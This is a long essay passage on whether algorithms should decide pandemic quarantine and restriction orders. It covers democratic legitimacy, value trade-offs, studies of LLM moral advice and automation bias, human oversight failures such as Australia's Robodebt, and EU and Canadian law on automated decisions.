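In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher raised a different worry, about democratic legitimacy. "Algocracy" is his term for government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- For a public decision to be legitimate, the people subject to it must be able to take part in the process and understand it.
- Governments increasingly use algorithms that leave people little room to do either.
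- So such decisions become less legitimate, even if their results improve.

Danaher compares this with the old problem of rule by experts. To anyone who claims power because they know more, the political philosopher David Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing exactly when to close schools doesn't give an epidemiologist the right to close them, and greater accuracy doesn't give a program that right either.

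Most citizens have never helped set a quarantine period, however, and few could follow the epidemic models that ministers relied on in 2020. They elected representatives who could overrule the experts, and they could vote those representatives out. If a legislature adopts an algorithm, publishes its rules and can repeal it, citizens have about as much control over it as over any other part of government. Germany's emergency brake took effect automatically once infections passed a threshold, and it was more open to democratic challenge than many decisions ministers made in person.

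This reply works only if legislators know what they are approving. A threshold of 100 infections per 100,000 people is easy to understand, but a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs is harder. Legislators don't need to follow every step of its calculation, but they do need to know its objective and weights, how often it is wrong and about whom, and how to switch it off. China's early health codes would have failed nearly all of these requirements, since the authorities didn't publish how the program chose a colour.

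### Reasons from someone who can answer

The people under restriction may have a further claim, which concerns how the state treats each of them:

- The state owes a reason to everyone it confines.
- Giving a reason means standing behind it, listening to objections and being willing to change the decision.
- A program can print an explanation, but it can't stand behind one.
- So a person must decide every restriction.

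Sparrow similarly thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and that denying them this treats the dead like vermin. Weizenbaum warned in 1972, in a passage Berry quotes, that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. The Tianjin student whose code turned red and then green again without explanation was in almost the same position.

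The premises don't support such a sweeping conclusion, though. No official considered each resident's case before the German curfew applied, but residents were still given reasons for it. Parliament had debated the rule, and the Constitutional Court had heard objections to it. An individual also needs a way to show that the rule was wrongly applied to him or shouldn't apply in his circumstances. A wall may have separated him from an infected colleague, or his mother's funeral may be tomorrow. So a person should have to justify the rule and hear requests for exceptions, but needn't sign every order. Israel issued roughly half a million orders in four months, and signatures on that many would have meant little.

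Because a quarantine can end before anyone hears the appeal, the state also has to provide a fast hearing, or have a person examine the case before the order takes effect.

A modern chatbot could do part of the job. Within a minute, it could ask about the wall, reply to what the worker said and cancel the order, and he might well prefer it to a helpline that never answers. But its explanation may not describe what produced the order, and it has no office to lose. If being answerable means facing consequences for a bad decision, making a chatbot more fluent doesn't make it answerable.

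### Values without a common scale

An optimiser needs an exchange rate between the harms it compares. Some philosophers think that for the most important values there isn't one:

- To choose by calculation between life, liberty and livelihood, one needs a common scale on which to measure them.
- No such scale exists.
- So calculation can't make the choice, and people must.

The claim is stronger than saying that the choice is difficult or that the data are poor. In the earlier city example, policy A led to fewer infections and policy B to fewer restricted person-days. If one infection counts as exactly 150 restricted person-days, the policies are equally bad, with a total harm of 550,000 each. If they really were equal, any small improvement should break the tie. A version of A with ten fewer infections would have a total of 548,500 and would clearly be better than B.

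A councillor might think hard about A and B and be unable to say that either is better. She might still be unable to say after learning that A would lead to ten fewer infections than expected. If so, she didn't think the two were equal, because then this improvement would have made A better in her view. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and many take it as evidence that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them precisely.

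It might instead show that she is unsure of her own weights. Either way, a program can represent her position with a range of weights. If she is confident that preventing an infection is worth between 60 and 300 person-days, the program can rule out any policy that does worse than some alternative at every weight in that range, and leave the choice among the rest to her. It would give no answer for A and B, because her range does not settle which is better.

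However, the conclusion that people must make the remaining choice needs more support. If there is no correct answer, neither the councillor nor the program can find one, and a coin toss would do as well. A better argument is that the city's residents will have to live with the trade-off, and that choosing it together is part of governing themselves. This argument is about who has the authority to choose, so it would hold even if the values could be measured on the same scale.

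Danaher draws nearly the opposite conclusion from such conflicts. Following the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, he calls a choice tragic if it involves moral claims that can't all be met, so that every option leaves a moral stain. His example is a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. Some philosophers reply that the doctor does nothing wrong, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others would say her duty is settled by calculating which rescue saves more years of healthy life. Danaher thinks neither answer matches the experience of making such choices, in which the claims of the person who isn't saved don't go away.

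People facing a tragic choice can pretend it isn't tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and bear the guilt. Each option has drawbacks, and handing the choice over normally just moves the guilt to another person. A machine feels no guilt, so Danaher argues that delegating to one can have smaller drawbacks, and that a responsibility gap is sometimes, but not always, welcome. He also warns that some designs could make the burden heavier.

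His argument is persuasive for an exhausted doctor who would otherwise have to choose between patients, but much less so for a minister who decides how long millions of people must stay at home. Bearing that burden is part of the minister's job, and the discomfort may push him to consider measures such as sick pay or a shorter quarantine. Delegation also doesn't remove the tragic choice completely. Somebody still has to tell the machine whether to count lives or years of life, and that person faces the doctor's dilemma on a larger scale.

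### The case for handing the decision over

Real officials can be slow or self-interested, though people who defend human judgment often have an ideal official in mind. Britain's public inquiry found that the government acted too late in early 2020, and officials in Zhengzhou used health codes to stop a protest.

Officials are also inconsistent, even in matters of liberty. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared the decisions of US immigration judges. In the Miami court, a Colombian asylum seeker had an 88% chance of success with one judge and a 5% chance with another. The applicants' cases differed, but it is hard to explain so large a gap unless the judges also differed a great deal.

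Statistical rules have also done well against experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared the two in predicting health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%.

Put together, the case for delegation looks like this:

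- People under restriction have a strong claim to decisions that are timely, accurate, consistent and impartial.
- A well-tested program with published weights can meet that claim better than officials can.
- A legislature may give power to bodies that it doesn't direct from day to day, such as a central bank or a medicines regulator.
- So it may give power over restrictions to such a program, and sometimes should.

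The evidence on accuracy concerns prediction only. Researchers could test the prediction rules because each case had an outcome, such as whether a patient relapsed. No later event will show whether a coworker's illness mattered three times as much as the warehouse worker's wages. Better forecasts can still make moral disagreement matter less by showing that one policy is worse on every count. The need for speed is a reason to automate only the application of a rule that someone has already approved.

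Consistency and impartiality do matter in the moral decision. An official who thinks a day's confinement matters less for a migrant has made a moral error, and giving everyone's confinement the same fixed weight would prevent him from acting on it. But a written rule can fix the weight without AI, and a rule can be wrong even when it is applied consistently. Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, describe two such rules for distributing vaccines.

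In December 2020, an algorithm at Stanford's medical centre gave very few of the first vaccine doses to frontline doctors. It gave priority to the oldest and youngest staff, although most frontline workers were in between, and it didn't account for whether someone treated COVID-19 patients. In early 2021, the German state of Bavaria used software to give vaccination appointments to people aged 80 or over and to younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. It ranked the older group by their true age but gave each younger person a random number between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old therefore ranked below about 95% of the younger people, and a 90-year-old below nearly half of them. Staff had to contact 80-year-olds individually because so few were getting appointments.

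Presumably nobody in Bavaria had decided that 80-year-olds should wait. But outsiders could find the error, and that is the strongest argument for explicit rules. If a clerk had quietly favoured younger people, it might have taken months to notice, and the clerk might not have known he was doing it. Citizens can argue about a published weight, test what it implies and vote to change it, which helps with the moral decision as well as with prediction. Requiring an explicit number might, however, prevent a reasonable political compromise. Two parties may agree on ten days of quarantine for entirely different reasons, when they could never have agreed on how many days at home are justified to prevent one infection.

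The comparison with agencies is also weaker than it looks. The Bank of England sets interest rates independently, but the government sets the inflation target it must meet. A program that adjusted restrictions to meet an objective chosen by legislators would fit this model. One that decided how much a worker's liberty is worth would have more power than most agencies do. An agency's staff can also notice when their instructions produce absurd results, and can tell parliament or resign. A program would need a person alongside it with the knowledge and power to do the same.

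Defenders of delegation can draw a more general argument from the philosopher Joseph Raz. He holds that an authority is legitimate over people if following its directions would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. A traveller with no symptoms already has a reason not to infect others, and a good risk estimate is a better guide to when she should stay at home than her own guess. The argument works well where the reasons are clear and only the facts are in doubt, but it doesn't settle whose view the program should follow when citizens disagree about the reasons themselves.

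### What better AI would change

Some of these objections depend on the limits of existing systems, and others on who is entitled to decide.

| Objection | Would better AI weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Computers aren't wise, or don't care about outcomes | Yes, if they became wise or came to care, though it is unclear how anyone would test for caring |
| Nobody can foresee what a learning system will do | Yes, as far as its behaviour became more predictable |
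| Citizens and legislators can't understand the system | Partly, if it could explain itself accurately |
| Life, liberty and livelihood lack a common scale | No, because there would still be no rate to discover |
| Citizens haven't given the system the power to decide | No, because only a political decision could give it that power |
| The state owes people reasons from someone answerable | Mostly no, because an office and its duties come from law |

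Mitchell thinks Smith is still right that AI lacks judgment, although she grants that its reckoning is now good enough to win gold medals in mathematics competitions. Recent studies of moral advice from large language models have produced more mixed results, partly because they test different things.

Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who rated both sets of advice found the model's, on average, slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This is impressive for a system said to be incapable of judgment. But the study measured how good the advice seemed to raters, who may have been responding partly to its tone or polish, and nobody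 had to live with the consequences of following it.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models give consistent moral advice. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second experiment found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases also appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers traced them to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

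Either bias could do harm in a quarantine office. A model might answer no both to "Should he stay at home?" and to "Should he go to work?" A preference for inaction would tend to lead to fewer restrictions, whatever the risk. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may do better, because different training might remove a bias that comes from training. Officials can also ask every question in both forms and treat conflicting answers as a warning.

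In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed participants advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice swayed participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. An official who is free to ignore a model's advice may therefore still adopt the model's values without noticing.

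If these problems disappeared and a model gave better moral advice than any minister, ministers would have an excellent reason to consult it, and those who rejected its advice should have to explain why. But better advice wouldn't give the model the right to confine anyone, just as a wise foreign judge can't send a Greek hotel worker home unless Greek law gives her that power.

### Public attitudes to machine decisions

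*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants generally preferred that a human make the moral decision, apparently because they saw machines as unable to think or feel fully. This preference held even when the machine's decision turned out well, though participants were more accepting of a machine that only advised a person.

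Lünich and Kieslich studied attitudes to a decision made during the pandemic, the order of vaccination. They surveyed 1,602 people in Germany, selected by quota from an online panel. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that either a computer system or human decision-makers had set the order, and that either teachers or prisoners would get priority. Teachers and prisoners both faced a high risk of infection, so a system designed to protect those most at risk could plausibly have favoured either.

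Respondents had mixed feelings about using automated systems to distribute vaccines, and those who trusted such systems in general thought the idea more workable. Respondents saw a decision as less legitimate if it favoured a group they didn't want to put first, such as prisoners. Trust in the decider didn't soften this effect, although Lünich and Kieslich had expected it to. The effect was similar for human and automated decisions.

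The survey covered one country at one moment, and no respondent's own appointment depended on the answer. Teachers and prisoners also contrast unusually sharply, so people might pay more attention to who decides when the choice is between groups like teachers and bus drivers. Still, the result suggests that governments can't rely on a trusted algorithm to make an unpopular priority acceptable. Lünich and Kieslich likewise conclude that trustworthy systems don't necessarily lead to legitimate ones.

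The study measured legitimacy as respondents' opinion of a decision, which is different from whether the decision is justified. Governments need to know such opinions, because people who reject a rule may not follow it. But people can accept a system because they don't know how often it is wrong, or because its mistakes affect other people. They can also reject a good decision because they dislike the people it helps. If most respondents would rather make prisoners wait, that doesn't lower the risk of infection in a crowded prison or weaken the prisoners' claim to protection.

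## Does human oversight of automated decisions work?

Many laws let governments use automated decisions as long as a person oversees them. Human oversight means that somebody can understand, question, change or stop an algorithm's output. Oversight protects the warehouse worker only if a reviewer notices that the order restricting him is wrong and cancels it, and reviewers often fail to do so.

### What a reviewer needs

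A reviewer needs enough time, relevant information, competence, and the authority to change the result without being penalised. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out similar conditions and gives an example of what happens without them. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

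Human review makes more sense if the reviewer can find out something that isn't in the software's data. Suppose a reviewer sees that a worker's phone spent 20 minutes within two metres of an infected colleague's phone. The software used the same data, so she will probably reach the same conclusion. She has to ring him to learn that there was a wall between him and his colleague. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine.

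### Ten minutes for each order

Suppose a health authority issues 10,000 orders a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 1,667 hours a day, so the authority would need about 208 reviewers working eight hours each. To cover all seven days with reviewers who work five, it would have to employ about 290. An officer who has to sign 400 orders between eight and noon has 36 seconds for each.

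The reviews could still be worth the time they take. If quarantine lasts ten days, freeing 21 wrongly restricted people spares them 210 days at home, slightly more than the 208 working days spent on reviews. That would require overturning only about one order in 500. It may be harder to find 290 competent people within weeks, when hospitals and contact-tracing teams need them too.

### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

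Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, and they might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

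Wrong AI advice did much less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, an AI that was right more than about a quarter of the time would improve average accuracy. Participants may have resisted wrong advice better because they had already given their own answer.

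The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work. If an officer can approve a quarantine order with one click but has to write a paragraph to cancel it, she will probably let more wrong orders stand.

Automation bias isn't inevitable, though. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to be careful. All four that didn't find it gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs, and the bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it under those conditions.

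### Reviewers who overrule good advice

Reviewers can also cause harm by disagreeing with a machine. In the largest relevant experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had performed well.

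One group of professionals decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its system might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed the AI's advice as often as the second group did. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair system showed no such preference, and those with the generic system favoured men.

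Yet neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred, which is called selective overriding. However, the professionals' preferences influenced their choices no more with AI than without it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

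*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies of American judges who saw risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges often overruled recommendations to release people and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But the paper also cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

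Whether human review of quarantine orders helps depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 orders went to people who were never exposed, for instance because the software located a phone wrongly. Reviewers cancel 60% of these but also 5% of the correct orders, so they free 300 people who weren't exposed and 475 who were. If 6% of exposed people are infected, the 475 include about 28 infected people. By the threshold formula, these reviews do more good than harm only if H, the harm averted by restricting an infected person, is less than about 26 times R, the burden on an uninfected one.

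### Improving the reviewer's tools

Several changes to software and procedure seem to improve oversight, at least in experiments. Green's list includes asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, which is consistent with the X-ray results.

A system can also withhold its advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who judged some patient cases without AI and others with it. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more true cases. A quarantine system that withheld advice about doubtful contacts might therefore lead to fewer needless orders but more missed infections.

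Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people oversee automated decisions. The EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, who made worse choices when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. By contrast, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer in a simulated parole task. An explanation might reveal that a quarantine score depends heavily on postcode, but it can't reveal facts missing from the data, such as a wall between two people recorded as contacts.

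### From clinics and courts to quarantine offices

None of these experiments tested quarantine officers. Most research on oversight uses artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI at work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The exact percentages almost certainly don't apply to quarantine officers, but some of the causes probably do.

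*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes automation bias as most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. A health office in a pandemic could easily meet all three conditions. Its software may also be poor. Cave and his co-authors cite a review of 145 models for diagnosing COVID-19, all with a high risk of statistical bias. A quarantine officer may have nothing to look at except the system's own record, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram.

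A quarantine officer does have two advantages over a judge. A judge may wait years to learn whether a released defendant reoffends, and never learns what a detained one would have done. A quarantine officer can often learn within two weeks whether a contact tested positive, so an authority could give reviewers regular feedback. She can also ring the person affected. Both advantages depend on the authority giving her the test results and time for the call. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months in an American child-welfare agency and similarly concluded, in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, that algorithms can support staff judgement if the agency's procedures fully support it too.

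### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that an agency can avoid restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve them with little or no review, that discretion often makes decisions worse, and that no policy defined "meaningful" precisely enough to test.

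He also objects that the promise of oversight makes bad systems look safe. An agency can praise its algorithm as more accurate than people, then point to human review when critics mention the algorithm's errors. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little control over the system, so the problem is misplaced blame rather than a responsibility gap.

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm, with evidence that any human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

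Green makes a strong case against laws that merely require a person somewhere in the process, but a weaker one against hearings for people who object. Most of his evidence concerns reviewers who try to improve a prediction, whereas a worker who reports that a wall separated them from an infected person adds a fact that the algorithm lacked. His objection to such hearings is mainly practical, since people have to ask for them after the harm has begun and many don't know how.

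### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

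Suppose a woman earned AU$26,000 in the first half of a year and correctly claimed benefits while unemployed in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives AU$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. To dispute the resulting debt, she might need payslips from years earlier.

The government demanded AU$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. According to Keppler, a journalist writing in Academy of Management Today, a court found that the government had wrongly recovered AU$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to an AU$1.2 billion settlement, much of it refunds and cancelled debts.

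Staff were formally responsible for checking debts, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for volume. Appeals worked better for individuals. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging for more than two and a half years, until a test case in the Federal Court led it to stop.

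Cabinet approval had not prevented the error either. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, but the proposal to cabinet did not disclose this. The algorithm was simple arithmetic, so better AI would not have saved the scheme. A pandemic system could fail in the same way if a court corrected one person's quarantine and the health ministry kept applying the unlawful rule to everyone else.

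### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously. A quarantine order clearly meets this test. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person explicitly consents, and decisions authorised by a law that protects people's interests. A government would normally need such a law to automate quarantine decisions. Because these decisions use health data, it would also have to show a substantial public interest or obtain explicit consent. Article 23 lets lawmakers restrict the right further to protect public health, if necessary and proportionate.

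Article 22 may still apply when an officer signs the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after the German credit agency of that name supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to an infection score if officers almost always quarantine the people it flags, though the Court was ruling on credit.

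In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the original Article 22 still applies.

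The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act includes AI that public authorities use to assess a health risk posed by someone who intends to enter, or has entered, a member state. A system like Eva would probably count. Annex III doesn't list quarantining residents, so the Act might treat the traveller's assessment as high-risk but not the warehouse worker's. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If Australia had been in the EU, Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act but within Article 22 of the GDPR.

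Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but neither sets a minimum time for each case or protects overseers who often disagree with the system's output.

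The Act's emergency exceptions are limited. Article 46 lets a national authority approve a high-risk system before the usual conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on oversight. Civil protection authorities can start using a system before approval if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They must request approval without undue delay, and if it is refused, they must stop using the system and discard its results.

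These duties were due to apply from August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month, and the duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. If a pandemic began before then, governments could use AI to assess travellers without meeting these duties, although the GDPR would still apply.

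Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by how serious and how reversible their effects are. A person must make the final decision if the likely impact is high or very high, but software may decide alone at the lower levels. This seems sensible, since it puts reviewers where the stakes are greatest. But the lower levels cover effects that are short-term and probably reversible, and an agency might describe a ten-day quarantine that way even if a worker loses his job because of it. The directive also binds only federal bodies, so it doesn't cover a province's orders to its own residents.

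### Three ways to organise oversight

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor a system and intervene in exceptional cases, and people who set its goals and review its overall performance. Oversight of quarantine orders could be designed around any of these three roles.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
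|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every order | Visible mistakes in a record, before the order takes effect | Facts missing from the record, a bad rule, infected people who were never flagged |
| People review samples and hear appeals | Recurring faults, and facts that the restricted person can supply | Rare faults, and mistakes affecting people who don't appeal |
| People approve the rule and software applies it | Unlawful rules and unacceptable thresholds, before anyone is restricted | Wrong data, software faults and unusual circumstances |

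Only a review of every order can correct an individual mistake before it takes effect without the affected person having to complain. It is also the most expensive design, and a high approval rate doesn't show whether it is working. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a domestic-violence risk tool, in 95% of cases, according to an audit cited by the EDPS. The police may have been deferring to the tool, or it may usually have been right. Airports get better evidence by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that staff check. A health authority could likewise add 50 deliberately faulty orders to the queue, count how many the reviewers approved, and stop all 50 from going out.

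Checking a random sample of orders takes far fewer reviewers than checking them all. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 300 orders from the day's 10,000, 5% of all recipients appeal, and each appeal hearing takes 20 minutes. That would take about 27 reviewers instead of 208. If a fault affects 1% of orders, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But it would include only about three of the 100 faulty orders, so the authority would have to trace the cause and find the others. If the fault affects only ten people in 10,000, the chance of including any of them falls to 26%, so they depend on appeals, which failed many people in Israel and China.

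Human approval of the rule requires the least work and is the only design that directly addresses the moral decision, but it does not catch errors in how the rule is later applied. Canada's Auditor General reported that a June 2022 update caused the country's border app, ArriveCAN, to send mistaken quarantine instructions to about 10,000 travellers. The quarantine rule had not changed, so approving it again would not have prevented the error.

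An authority also has to test a random sample of people the software didn't flag, because checking orders can't find infected people who never received one. Eva similarly kept testing travellers from countries that looked safe.

The designs work better together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which staff can ignore the AI's assessment of one applicant, while separate overseers look for wider problems and can switch the assessment off. For quarantine, people could approve the rule, software could apply it, and reviewers could check a sample of orders and hear appeals within a day. Reviewers could examine an order before it takes effect only when the data are doubtful or the burden is unusually heavy. If 500 of the 10,000 orders needed this review, 21 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each, long enough to call the worker and ask about the wall.

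## Which people should decide?

People have to approve the rule that sends the warehouse worker home and hear his objection when the rule is wrong. The table compares eight candidates for these two roles, with approximate speeds.

| Who | What they can decide well | How fast | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | How much burden a given reduction in infections justifies | Hours to days | Parliament and voters |
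| Legislatures | Legal limits, compensation, expiry dates | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Voters |
| Health officials | How a rule applies to a particular person | Hours | Ministers and courts |
| Scientific advisers | What a measure would probably achieve, and how sure anyone can be | Days to weeks | The government that appoints them, and other scientists |
| Ethics committees | Whether the reasons for a rule are consistent, and whom it overlooks | Days to weeks | Whoever appoints them |
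| Courts | Whether a rule is lawful, and whether an order fits the person | Days for an urgent order, months for a full ruling | Higher courts, through published reasons |
| Citizens' panels | Which trade-offs people accept once they know the facts | Weeks to months | Usually nobody |
| Companies that build the tools | What the software can do and how often it fails | Days | Shareholders, customers and regulators |

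The main argument for letting ministers set the weights is that, of the possible decision-makers, only they can both act within hours and be removed by voters. But they have an interest in looking decisive, and a cabinet may share blind spots. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, identifies the cabinet's narrow range of experience as one factor in poor decisions during COVID-19.

Courts give the most careful reasons, but often too late to affect the decision. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the "emergency brake" pandemic restrictions in November 2021, about five months after they had expired. Companies can act faster than any public body, but voters can't overrule them, as with the conditions Apple and Google set for contact-tracing apps.

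### Advising and deciding in Britain

*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), by the former judge Heather Hallett, who chaired Britain's public inquiry, looks closely at how scientists and ministers divided the work. The main scientific committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. It gave advice but had no power to make policy. Patrick Vallance, who chaired it as the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide".

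Ministers gave the public a different impression at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, when they said that they were "following the science", or something close to it. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase by 28 February, because many decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle. The government kept using it. Hallett concluded that it obscured ministers' responsibility and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists received.

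Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister for most of the pandemic, defended the phrase, saying that scientists offered advice and politicians considered it and then decided. That may well be how decisions were made, but the complaint was about what the public heard. Angela McLean, a senior government scientist, pointed out that scientists stood beside ministers at press conferences while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence.

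Scientists also made political guesses. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller, said his committee was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers hadn't told the modellers what they would consider, so a guess limited the evidence ministers received. An engineer who leaves a measure out of an optimiser's list of options can limit a minister's choices in the same way.

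Many ministers found the evidence hard to use. In June 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. (If a contact's risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it has doubled, but 998 in 1,000 such contacts still aren't infected.) Ministers also mistook scenarios for forecasts, although scenarios show what would happen under stated assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and newspapers attacked the modellers when the worst case didn't happen. Hallett recommends training for decision-makers at the start of an emergency. Ministers who have to approve the weights in an optimiser would need it even more.

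SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single central view. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on one of its subgroups, thought this left out minority opinions and steered policy in one direction. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which scientist to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam, partly because reaching a consensus took at most two extra days. But she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and what the uncertainty depends on, and she wants advisers to offer a range of options. That seems right, because ministers can only weigh disagreements they know about.

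The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended that the UK's governments set out in their pandemic plans how they will make decisions. The UK government says it broadly agrees with the inquiry's recommendations.

### Ethicists and citizens' juries

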